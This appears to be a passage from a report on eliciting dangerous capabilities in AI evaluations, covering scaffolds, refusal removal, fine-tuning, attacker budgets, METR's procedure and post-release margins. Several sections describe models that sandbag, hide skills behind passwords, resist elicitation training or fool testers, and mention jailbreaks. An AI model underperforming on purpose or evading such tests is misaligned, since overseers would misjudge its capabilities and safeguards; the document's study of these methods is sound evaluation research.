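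Discarding the model's reasoning would be much harder to defend in a test for dangerous capabilities. If a developer's hacking evaluation used a scaffold that did this while its products kept the reasoning, the developer would be reporting less capability than its ordinary customers could get. OpenAI promises in its framework to use the best scaffolds available, which would rule this out. Anyone who uses an outside benchmark score as evidence of what a model can't do has to check for the same problem.

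### Splitting a gap by cause

The share of a gap attributed to each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. In Astra's results, the score rises by 63.4 points from the Standard harness with no reasoning to the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. If reasoning effort is raised first, it adds 27.5 points and the new scaffold then adds 35.9. If the scaffold is changed first, it adds 61.5 points and reasoning adds only 1.9, because the model already scores 96.7% with the new scaffold and no reasoning.

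With three changes there are more orders to choose from. Take the invented developer's score of 20 and the outsiders' 55 again, but suppose that there was no bug this time. The outsiders used a scaffold with better memory, added a debugger and a code runner, and raised the budget from 2 million to 50 million tokens. They then tested every combination:

| Set-up | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
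| The developer's original | 20 |
| Larger budget only | 22 |
| New scaffold only | 26 |
| New tools only | 28 |
| Tools and budget | 33 |
| Scaffold and budget | 36 |
| Scaffold and tools | 40 |
| All three | 55 |

The larger budget adds only 2 tasks when added first, because a model that forgets its earlier steps wastes the extra tokens. It adds 15 when added last, to a model that already has a good memory and the right tools. The scaffold adds 6 tasks when added first and 22 when added last, and the tools add 8 when first and 19 when last. Averaging over all six orders, which gives what game theorists call the Shapley value, assigns about 14 of the 35 points to the scaffold, 13 to the tools and 8 to the budget. This average treats the three causes evenly, but the developer never faced a choice in which the larger budget would have added exactly 8 points.

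The rows of the table are more useful than the shares for judging the developer. If the new scaffold appeared only after release, while the tools and the larger budget were standard practice, a proper test would have given 33, below the threshold of 50. If the developer already had the scaffold and the tools but kept the old token limit, it would have reported 40 instead of 55, and the limit alone would have kept the model below the threshold. If it defended the limit by noting that more tokens added only 2 tasks, it would be citing a result from a scaffold it no longer used.

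Each change to the set-up doubles the number of combinations to test, so five changes need 32. Outside testers can avoid most of this work by first establishing when each change became available. They then need to test only three set-ups: the developer's original, their own best, and one that combines everything a competent team could have used on the day of the developer's test.

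## Fine-tuning and models without safeguards

Unlike a new scaffold or a larger budget, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so an outsider who reports a high score with a fine-tuned model has, strictly speaking, tested a different model from the developer's. The extra training may have removed refusals, drawn out a skill the model already had, or taught it a new one. How the result reflects on the developer depends on which of these happened and on whether the attackers the developer worries about could do the same training.

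### What refusals hide

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and alter. One of the company's biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon, and human experts score about 20% on it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and gave the model more training in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

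Refusals hardly affected the rest of the study. The model had little reason to refuse most of the other biology tests, which look like ordinary laboratory work, and it never refused a hacking exercise. OpenAI's o3 refused 0.7% of the time on the hacking tests, so the team used the public version for comparison there, but it used a helpful-only o3 for biology. Testing the public version is therefore a serious mistake on some tests and harmless on others. Critics should check the refusal rate before blaming a low score on the use of the public version.

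A developer needs the helpful-only score because capability thresholds determine how strong the safeguards have to be. If refusals lower the score, the developer ends up arguing that a model needs no stronger safeguards because the existing ones worked during a test in which nobody was trying hard to get past them. Wallace and colleagues treat the helpful-only o3 as a proxy for what an attacker could get from the public model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Anthropic's 2025 fine-tuning minimum and the EU Code's rule on testers' access are based on the same reasoning.

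Removing refusals can distort a test. The training might damage other abilities, so Wallace and colleagues checked that their version refused almost nothing and still did as well on general science questions. The model might also stop refusing but do the task badly instead. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that training aimed only at open refusals could accidentally produce this hidden underperformance. Neither a low refusal rate nor a good score on harmless questions would reveal it.

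### What an outside fine-tuning result implies

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well. A prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the skill. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French dictionary is not.

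Suppose the outsiders in the invented case had reached their 55 out of 100 by fine-tuning. If they only removed refusals, the developer should already have had the same result from testing a helpful-only version. If it never tested one, its evaluation was clearly at fault. If it did and still got 20, the outsiders' gain came from something other than removing refusals.

If outside researchers train a model on five worked exercises and it then solves dozens of others that have little in common with those five, the model probably already had the skill when the developer tested it, because five examples could hardly have taught it so much. In that case, the developer's claim that the model lacked the skill was false, and the developer would struggle to explain why it had skipped such a small amount of training.

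If the outsiders fine-tuned the model on thousands of solved exercises, using several hundred thousand dollars of computing, the model may well have learned to hack from that training, and the developer's claim about the model it released could still be true. The result then matters mainly if the attackers considered in the developer's framework could get the data, the money and a way to train the model.

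Fine-tuning will often use between five and several thousand examples, a range in which it is hard to tell whether the training revealed a skill or taught it. Testing the fine-tuned model on tasks unlike its training examples helps. Outsiders can also give the same training to an older model that clearly lacks the skill. If the older model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill.

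### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can't tell how much of an ordinary model's ability an elicitation technique has missed, but they can test the technique on a model they have trained to hide an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They measured the models' real ability with the password, then tried to recover it without the password.

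Fine-tuning worked well on these models, which were small even by 2024 standards. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked performance on others, even those with different passwords.

The quality of the fine-tuning examples mattered more than their number. Examples from a mediocre model recovered only part of the skill, no matter how many the team used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude model.

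*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the hidden skills harder to reach by also altering the models' internal representations. Better prompts could still bring out the skill on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, but only further training restored it on programming tasks. The paper advises evaluators to fine-tune whenever they can.

Taylor and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran the exercise as a contest between two teams. The first team prepared five models, two of which hid skills. The other three were harmless, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages halfway through an answer, to make them look suspicious. The second team had to identify which models were hiding skills. After up to 160 hours of work without training the models, it had classified one of the five correctly and accused all three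 harmless ones. With fine-tuning and up to 80 more hours, it got only two right, partly because it ran out of time to train every model on every task.

On reviewing the results, the researchers found that training on one correct worked example from the test restored full performance in the two models with hidden capabilities. Training against refusals recovered none of the lost performance. Training on examples from other tasks helped the model that underperformed on nearly everything, but not the one that underperformed only on hacking.

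Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model was hiding. The hacking model's password raised its score on the InterCode-CTF tasks by 13 percentage points, while one worked example raised it by 35, so 22 of those points were not part of the skill the researchers had hidden. Harmless models sometimes gained too, most of all at noughts and crosses, where the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in its example.

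An outsider can't rely on the size of the gain from fine-tuning to prove that a model was hiding something, or that the developer overlooked a skill of a certain size. This is a minor problem for a developer that only wants the highest score the model can reach, because it can compare the fine-tuned score with the threshold and err on the side of caution.

### Models that underperform on purpose

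A password-locked model only crudely imitates one that holds back for its own reasons. A model of the second kind might also resist the training meant to expose it. Reinforcement learning strengthens a model's high-scoring attempts, so it depends on the model sometimes trying its best. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid good answers in biology and AI research tasks, then tried to recover the skill with reinforcement learning. Several of the models stayed near their low starting scores throughout because they produced too few good attempts to strengthen.

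Supervised training, which shows the model correct answers instead of waiting for it to produce them, recovered the biology skill after ten training steps. A strongly locked coding model took about a hundred steps. A developer that relies on reinforcement learning alone could therefore miss a skill that training on a small set of correct examples would have revealed.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, made the problem harder still. They took Qwen-3.6-35B, a recent open-weight model that is good at finding security flaws in code, and trained it not to report the kinds of flaw that a weaker model, standing in for a human supervisor, usually misses. They then trained it to keep withholding them under prompting and further training. The table gives the share of these hard flaws that each version reported.

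| Version | Simple request | Ten rounds of prompting | Brief training on unrelated conversations | Brief training on the weaker model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.2% | 76.5% | 32.0% | 23.5% |
| Locked with a password | 0.7% | 39.2% | 31.4% | 61.4% |
| Trained to resist elicitation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 7.8% |

A developer that tried all four techniques on the resistant version would have estimated that it could find about 8% of the flaws, while the original model found 71%. Eight times as much training on unrelated conversations raised the figure to 40%, and more than that made the model incoherent. A little more training on the weaker model's answers also broke down the resistant version's resistance.

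The top row shows that fine-tuning can make a model worse. The same training that helped to unlock the password-locked model cut the original model's score by more than half, because it used the weaker model's answers, which were mostly wrong on hard questions. A fine-tuned model that fails a test may have got worse in training, so developers should test a model both before and after fine-tuning and use the higher score.

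In its private reasoning, the resistant model still named the flaws about as often as the original did. A tester who could read that reasoning would have found the skill without training the model. This is one reason the access to chains of thought under the EU Code is useful. Finke and colleagues expect that future models may be able to reason without writing such evidence down.

Researchers are also trying to recover withheld skills by changing a model's internal activity while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) bases the claim in its title on tests of five kinds of model, but treats models with altered internal representations as the limit of what the method can handle. For password-locked models, its reference is the model's behaviour with the password, which a real evaluator would not have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability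 via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) raises this objection to such comparisons and uses a substitute that recovers part of the skill without the password.

It is unclear how closely any of this resembles a model deliberately underperforming. Jang and colleagues found that leading models can reason explicitly about avoiding good answers when they learn enough about their training, but were much less inclined to act on that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think that models that reason about their strategy could be easier to catch than their own models, or harder to catch if they adapt to the tests.

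Good examples may also be unavailable where they matter most. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that if a model is better than any human expert at some kind of attack, nobody can write the demonstrations that would elicit its full skill. By contrast, plenty of solutions exist for hacking exercises at the level of a student competition.

A developer has taken reasonable precautions if it trained its model on good examples from the test, read the model's reasoning and still got a low score, even if the model later turns out to have fooled it. A developer that only varied its prompts is much harder to excuse, because work since 2024 has repeatedly shown that prompts can miss capabilities that a single worked example reveals.

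### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss describes in unusual detail what a developer did before a release. The team tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. It assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch.

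In biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser, on a mix of public and internal data. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the two models did about equally well on average.

To improve the model's hacking, the team trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Its score on that test rose by less than the margin of error and remained below o3's. On the cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless it got hints. The team also tried supervised training on successful solutions and two ways of choosing among several attempts, but none of these added more than four points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional exercises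 at least once. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for an intruder trying to stay unnoticed.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this training had not brought the model to the High threshold in either field. The comparison with o3 supports that conclusion only if OpenAI was right to place o3 below High. By then the company was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so there was little room for error in placing o3.

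Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have elicited the model's full capabilities. Their hacking data contained no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were basic, and they cite published work showing that scaffolds that divide a task among several agents can do better. The scaffolds are the study's weakest point, since OpenAI promises in its framework to use the best ones available. The team explored only a simple scaffold improvement of its own, and a better scaffold might have fixed many of the model's failures, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

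An outsider who later got much more out of gpt-oss with a scaffold published before August 2025 could therefore fairly criticize OpenAI's evaluation. An outsider who spent ten million dollars on training to get the same result would have exceeded the resources of the attacker OpenAI described, and would first have to argue that OpenAI should have assumed a stronger one.

### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't stop others from training the model further or take back downloaded copies. Before gpt-oss appeared, people had published versions of several open-weight models with refusals removed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment of such a release should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning.

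Outside fine-tuning of an open-weight model is therefore foreseeable, and the developer's tests should include all three kinds. The developer can still defend a limit on how much it taught the model, because it can't test every data set that someone might assemble. But it can choose an attacker, state that attacker's budget, and spend about that much. If a group with a few thousand dollars then gets a far higher score by training on public data, the developer has little defence. The same result from a group with its own private collection of expert solutions is weaker evidence that the developer tested too little, unless the chosen attacker could have obtained something similar.

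### A hosted fine-tuning service

Some developers don't release their model's weights but let customers upload training examples, then train a private copy of the model on them. Customers can use the copy but can't download it. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability only if a prompt can elicit it, so their definition leaves out what these customers could do through fine-tuning. A developer that offers fine-tuning therefore has to test fine-tuned copies as well as the ordinary model.

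The developer is also in a good position to test fine-tuning, because it knows how many examples a customer may upload, what kinds of training it offers and which uploads its filters block. Suppose the outsiders in the invented case had uploaded 200 worked hacking exercises, paid the usual price and raised the score from 20 to 55. The developer could have run the same job before it opened the service. Whether the training revealed the skill or taught it matters little, because any customer could have got the same result. The experiments on hidden skills also used few examples, which suggests that a low limit on uploads offers little protection.

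The relevant date is when the fine-tuning service opened for that model, which may be months after the model's release. Tests that were adequate for a chat product could become inadequate if the developer adds a fine-tuning option without testing again. However, the developer can monitor what customers upload and withdraw the service, so a mistake is easier to correct than with open weights.

### Closed access

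If a developer offers neither weights nor a fine-tuning service, outsiders can train the model only if they steal it or the developer gives them access, as it might for an invited evaluator. Fine-tuning a comparable open-weight model may suggest what to look for in the closed one, but doesn't show what the closed one can do.

Whether a developer should have expected a thief to teach the model new skills depends on its framework. Anthropic's 2025 policy assumed that attackers might steal the weights, which made further training by the thief foreseeable. Anyone who can steal a leading model's weights probably also has the money and expertise to train it, so a developer that takes theft seriously has to test against a strong attacker. There is much less reason to spend millions of dollars finding out what a model could learn if its developer has good grounds for ruling theft out.

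A developer that keeps its model closed should still test it with refusals removed and after training on a few good examples. Jailbreaks can get past a closed model's refusals. If training on five examples brings out a skill, some user among a very large number may eventually find a prompt that does the same. A model that underperforms on purpose could use the skill without any user finding such a prompt.

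## How much elicitation effort is reasonable before release

Testers can always try another prompt or a bigger budget, so a developer needs a rule for when to stop. Under most company frameworks and the EU Code, a developer has done enough if the attackers it worries about could not have got more out of the model than its own testers did. Applying this rule means comparing two groups that differ in skill, money, time and access.

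### Comparing testers with an attacker

The AI Security Institute says attackers differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation methods, their knowledge of the subject (which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers), and their access to computing power. Testers rarely match an attacker on all three, so the developer has to work out how each difference affects the score.

Money is the easiest to handle, because testers can measure the score at several budgets and extend the curve. Suppose the invented developer spends $50 on each of its 100 tasks and its model scores 20, but the developer assumes in its framework that an attacker could spend $5,000 on one target. That is a hundred times the budget, or between six and seven doublings. At five points per doubling, roughly the rate in AISI's illustration for hacking tasks, the attacker would reach about 53, above the threshold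 of 50. Running all the tasks at $5,000 each would cost $500,000, but running a random sample of ten would cost $50,000 and show whether the score keeps rising.

That check matters because long extrapolations are unreliable. Wallace and colleagues got their figure of 367 attempts per professional hacking exercise by fitting a curve to gpt-oss's scores, while they reported scores for 12 attempts. A slightly different curve could have given a very different number.

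Testers usually have more skill than the attacker, so their failure to elicit a dangerous capability is stronger evidence that the attacker would fail too. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology training data probably took more expertise than a novice has, so their result is a high estimate of what a novice could get. If experts succeed, the developer still doesn't know whether a novice would, since the experts may have supplied part of the answer. The developer can either assume a novice would succeed or run a trial with novices.

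A novice's time is harder to convert into testers' time. A novice working full time for a year puts in about 2,000 hours, while six testers working eight-hour days for 20 days put in 960. The testers are more skilled and can divide up the work, but they can't make a laboratory culture grow faster. Public methods also improve over a year, so the developer has to allow for that with a safety margin.

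An attacker can improve a cybersecurity agent considerably with very little money. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, at a cost of under $36. The attacker could make repeated attempts, allow more turns per attempt, have the model rewrite its prompt after each failure, fine-tune it on its own successes, or have it redesign its scaffold, but could not use outside help such as a stronger model. The unimproved agent solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF tasks in a single attempt. Rewriting the prompt helped most, raising that rate by more than 40% in relative terms with only one extra call to the model per attempt.

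The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a small open-weight model from 2024, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current systems. The price is more useful, because almost any attacker who belongs in a safety framework could afford $36. A developer therefore has no good reason to leave out methods this cheap.

Attackers who can't keep retrying, for instance because a login page locks them out, have to prepare in advance, perhaps by fine-tuning the model on a replica of the target. Wei and colleagues found that such preparation quickly uses up a small budget, and recommend assessing these targets separately from those that allow unlimited attempts. They also recommend that testers at least raise the number of attempts and turns until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped. That may be impossible for recent models, since McFadyen and colleagues found that scores on AISI's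 hacking tasks had not levelled off even at 50 million tokens. Testers then have to use the attacker's budget as the stopping point.

### What an attacker could extract and what a deployment could unlock

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a person could get a model to do through prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do if something it encounters in use triggers behaviour that testing did not. In both, the developer replaces someone or something it doesn't trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous.

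With human attackers, the developer mostly has to compare the testers' labour and skill with the attackers'. Redwood's hundred contractors outnumber lone terrorists, but they would be a much weaker stand-in for criminal hackers, who are far more numerous and can earn money from each success. The EU's Code of Practice lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the things that affect risk. The number matters because each additional attacker is another chance that someone finds a method the testers missed.

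The attacker's budget is irrelevant to the second purpose. A model might do badly in a test because it recognises the test, then do well for an ordinary customer who isn't trying to extract anything. Redwood suggests that a developer rule this out by first listing the reasons a model might underperform: sandbagging, a remaining aversion to harmful tasks, or imitating what a typical person would write when it could do better. Helpful-only training should remove any of these habits that appear across many kinds of task. The developer then has to argue that the model isn't underperforming on just a few important tasks, which general training could miss.

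Fine-tuning on dangerous tasks can support that last step, but only if the model also holds back on the tasks used for training. Redwood gives the example of a developer that has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model holds back only when asked to collude, and only the test tasks involve collusion, the training may not stop it from holding back.

When Redwood published its post, it thought models could not yet sandbag in such a targeted way, so prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. This is harder to assume now that Jang and colleagues have found that leading models can reason explicitly about avoiding good answers. Such sandbagging also limits the attacker standard as a defence. Showing that the developer put more effort into elicitation than every attacker in its framework doesn't help if an ordinary user's request brings out a skill the developer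 reported as missing.

### METR's procedure

METR's 2024 guidelines describe how a team with limited time could estimate what a moderate amount of further elicitation would achieve, without doing all of it. They assume two sets of tasks, one for practice and one for the final test.

The team first fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it at least a command line, room to reason in writing and a way to manage tasks too long for its memory. METR expects developers to have considerably better scaffolds than this minimum. As a check, the model shouldn't be noticeably worse than older ones at basic skills such as using its tools in the right format.

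The team then runs the practice tasks, reads the failures and sorts them by how easy they are to fix:

- A spurious failure has a simple fix that would work on almost any task. The agent might hand in its answer unchecked with most of its tokens unspent. An attentive person with no special expertise could spot the mistake, and it tends to recur in the same direction.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Better tools might help, but they would take a lot of work to build.
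- A tradeoff has an easy fix that could do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would hurt it on tasks that need care.

Before the final test, the team must fix every spurious failure it has seen and try in good faith to fix the others. It can stop once it has dealt with all the major causes of failure, or the five most important if new ones keep appearing. During the final test, it fixes any remaining spurious failures or counts those runs as successes, and leaves real failures alone. For failures that involve tradeoffs, the team can either patch them during the final test or try for a general fix beforehand and accept whatever failures remain.

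This choice can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. In a variation on the invented case, 10 of the 80 failures are spurious, 25 are tradeoffs and 45 are real. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score from 20 to 30. If one team patches every tradeoff and all 25 runs then succeed, its score is 55. If another team looks for a general fix on the practice tasks, and that fix makes 8 of the 25 runs succeed, its score is 38. Both teams followed the guidelines, but only the first team's score is above the threshold. A developer in this position should publish both scores.

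METR also wants the team to look for warning signs. Success should fall gradually as tasks get harder, so failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If dropping or repeating runs lowers the total score, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the final ones suggests the team tuned its set-up too closely to the practice set. The team should also try the whole procedure on a model whose ability it already knows, and an outside reviewer can read the records of failed runs to check whether the team sorted them honestly.

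In their closing declaration, testers state that they know of no easy improvement and don't expect another team to do significantly better. The footnote to the declaration sets a weaker standard, under which testers need only vouch that there are no "known approaches that will predictably yield large performance improvements", even if another team trying a hundred strategies might find a large improvement within a week. The weaker standard is more sensible, because hardly anyone could honestly sign the stronger one for a model that thousands of people are about to start using.

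### Fifty groups against six testers

Developers can further argue that a later gap proves nothing about how hard they tried, because outsiders can spend so many more hours on the model that someone was bound to do better. Six testers working eight-hour days for 20 days put in 960 hours. If 50 outside groups each spend 100 hours on the model after release, they put in 5,000 hours, more than five times as many.

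How much elicitation effort is reasonable before release depends on how hard the better method was to find. Suppose each outside group has some fixed chance of finding it in 100 hours, and the developer's testers find it at the same rate per hour. The table also shows six testers with only one week, or 240 hours in total.

| One group's chance of finding the method in 100 hours | Six testers miss it in 20 days | Six testers miss it in one week | At least one of 50 groups finds it |
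|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 95% | 64% |
| 5% | 61% | 88% | 92% |
| 20% | 12% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 19% | over 99.9% |

The argument works well for the 5% method, which a diligent team would miss more often than not and somebody outside would almost certainly find. It doesn't work for a method that half the groups find, because a team that really spent 960 hours on elicitation would miss it about once in 800 cases. Critics should therefore ask how many groups found the method without having read about it first. This is hard to count, since groups that find nothing seldom publish.

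The calculation overstates how well the developer's team would do in some ways. Fifty groups will try a wider range of ideas than six colleagues who sit together. If building the tests and analysing the results takes up half of the 20 days, the team's chance of missing the 20% method rises from 12% to 34%.

The developer's testers, however, have advantages that outsiders lack. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model is public, its safeguards can hide what it can do, and usage limits can prevent outsiders from running enough tests. Developers can test a version without refusals and fine-tune it on whatever they like. They can also see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which helps them estimate success rates with fewer runs. They know what went into the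 training. When Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, they used OpenAI's most effective in-house training methods and some of its internal data, which no outside group could have done. If each of the developer's hours is worth three outside hours, the developer's chance of missing the 5% method in 20 days falls from 61% to 23%.

The more basic reply is that the developer isn't required to beat all 50 groups. Redwood Research thinks a developer probably can't replicate the whole machine-learning research community, and the developer's contractors only have to outdo lone terrorists. An attacker with 100 hours is comparable to one outside group, and most of the 50 groups aren't attackers.

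The weak point in this reply is that attackers can use published methods. If a security company publishes a scaffold that took months to build, anyone can download it the same day. Redwood answers that the contractors can read the same publications and so stay ahead of the attackers, provided the developer repeats the tests as methods improve. A single test before release accounts only for what attackers can do at that time, so the developer needs either a safety margin or a schedule for retesting to account for later improvements.

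### Three hard cases

Whether a developer is at fault for missing a simple prompt change depends on how hard the change was to find. In Project Naptime, adding one sentence that told Gemini 1.5 Flash to exploit a flaw nearly tripled its score. A helpful sentence can be hard to find because the possibilities are endless, but this one was easy to find because it only stated the task. Under METR's guidelines, the lack of a basic fact that would help on every task is a spurious failure, and a developer who leaves one in hasn't made a reasonable effort. A developer would bear little blame for missing a strange phrase that happened to work and that only one group in 50 had found.

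It is harder to judge whether developers should be expected to rewrite the prompt after each failure. In Wei and colleagues' comparison of published tests, the test in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini allowed 12 attempts per task and the one in Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed 30, but neither company rewrote prompts after failures. Both tests came before the paper, which cites similar ideas from 2023, so the most one could say is that the companies should have thought of it. A developer who leaves it out today has a much weaker excuse, at least for targets that an attacker can try repeatedly.

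Suppose that an outside company spent 3,000 hours developing a kind of scaffold that nobody had published, and raised the score from 20 to 55. If the framework's attacker is a novice, the developer did nothing wrong when it ran its test. If the attacker is a state programme, the fact that nobody had published the scaffold is a poor defence, because a state programme can develop its own methods in secret. The defence also fails if the developer had a comparable scaffold in house. Once the company publishes its scaffold, even the novice can use it, so the developer needs to test again.

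The last developer knew about a public scaffold that would probably have helped, but adapting it would have taken two weeks and the launch was on Friday. This omission is the hardest to excuse, because the developer chose the launch date and attackers don't have to meet it. The testers also couldn't honestly sign METR's declaration.

Charnock and colleagues observe that a model may change a good deal during 20 working days, so that testers end up examining a different version from the one the company releases. This is the one good argument for a short test, but a developer can address it by running the long tests on a nearly finished version, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, and then repeating a few of them on the final one.

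If the developer still wants to skip the scaffold, it should estimate how much the scaffold would have added to the score, for example by trying it on ten tasks or on an older model that the scaffold already works with. If adding that estimate to the score leaves the model far below the threshold, skipping the full test was reasonable. If it brings the model near the threshold, the developer should postpone the launch or release the model with the stronger safeguards.

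Outside evaluators who run out of time before a release, unlike developers, don't set the date. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests. If they miss a capability for lack of time, the developer that set the deadline can't use their low score as evidence that it tested thoroughly.

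## Safety margins for elicitation advances after release

Outsiders can often get more out of a model a year after its release than on its first day, even if the developer hasn't changed the weights. Scaffolds improve, programmers build tools that are easier for models to use, and somebody publishes a good set of training examples. A test result that was accurate in March may understate what people can do with the same model in December.

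Newer models add to the problem because they can write scaffolds for older ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds that raised weaker models' scores without changing their weights. The scaffolds improved when the models writing them spent more effort on reasoning, and they helped GPT-5.4-mini more than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started out stronger. The tests included puzzles about what other people believe, not dangerous skills, and on one test the best scaffolds turned the task into a set of rules. Even so, a developer's next model may make its previous one more capable.

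A company that retests a model only after further training would miss gains from later elicitation advances. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that safety frameworks schedule reassessment around training, so nobody examines a scaffold that changes between assessments. In their account, an agent that keeps revising its work in a fixed set-up gains less with each round, but a new scaffold may let the same model do things it couldn't do before. For example, an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation can then check repairs it couldn't check earlier.

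On 55 software-repair tasks, their agents did gain less with each round, though the tasks still unsolved were also harder. They propose an experiment that would hold the model fixed and change only the scaffold but haven't run it, so their claim about new scaffolds remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a developer whose score has stopped rising in its own scaffold has learned little about how the model would do in a better one.

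### Compute-equivalent gain

To decide how much room to leave, a developer needs a unit for the size of an improvement. Five extra points on a mathematics test and five on a hacking test may represent very different advances. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed asking how much more training computation would have bought the same improvement. They calculate this compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

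1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with computation *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same *C*, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training computation *C′* that a model would need to reach *p\** without the enhancement.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

The method assumes efficient training throughout, so that no smaller amount of computation would have given the same performance.

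One of their examples is Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, although it had a translation tool.

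When no larger model matched the enhanced one exactly, Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve. If multiplying training computation by *R* adds *D* points to a score, an enhancement that adds *d* points is equivalent to multiplying training computation by *R*^(*d*/*D*). On one mathematics test, about 200 times more computation raised the score by 20 points. A better way of training a model to check solutions added 8 points, equivalent to multiplying computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

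The table shows some of their estimates. The fine-tuning cost is a share of the computation used for the original training, and the running cost is a multiple of the cost without the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | 1× |
| Web browser | over 13 on one test | about 0.01% | 1× |
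| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one test, lower on others | none | 5× to 50× |
| Agent scaffold that searches among possible actions | over 10 on one programming test | none | about 80× |
| Trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on one test | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific texts | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | 1× |

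Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They estimated that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, which few organisations could afford, but a great many could afford these enhancements.

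The figures are three years old and describe models such as GPT-3, so they are a poor guide to the gains available today. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. Some estimates are absurd, such as a gain of 1.2 million on a hard mathematics test for a model that was fine-tuned on scientific texts and took a majority vote among its answers. A huge estimate can mean either that the enhancement worked very well or that extra training computation barely improved results on that test.

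The unit also doesn't work where a margin would be most useful. A language model without a scaffold can't run commands, so no amount of extra training would let it complete a hacking exercise on a live machine, and the scaffold's gain has no meaningful value. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one scaffold with another in such cases.

A developer also can't safely apply a gain measured on a small model to a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which applies the same measure to initial training methods, treats the gain as dependent on the computation used. An innovation that helps larger models more can seem to improve from year to year when only the models have grown. Gains from several enhancements don't simply multiply either. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns from combining them on the same task but had too little data to check.

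### How fast the gains arrive

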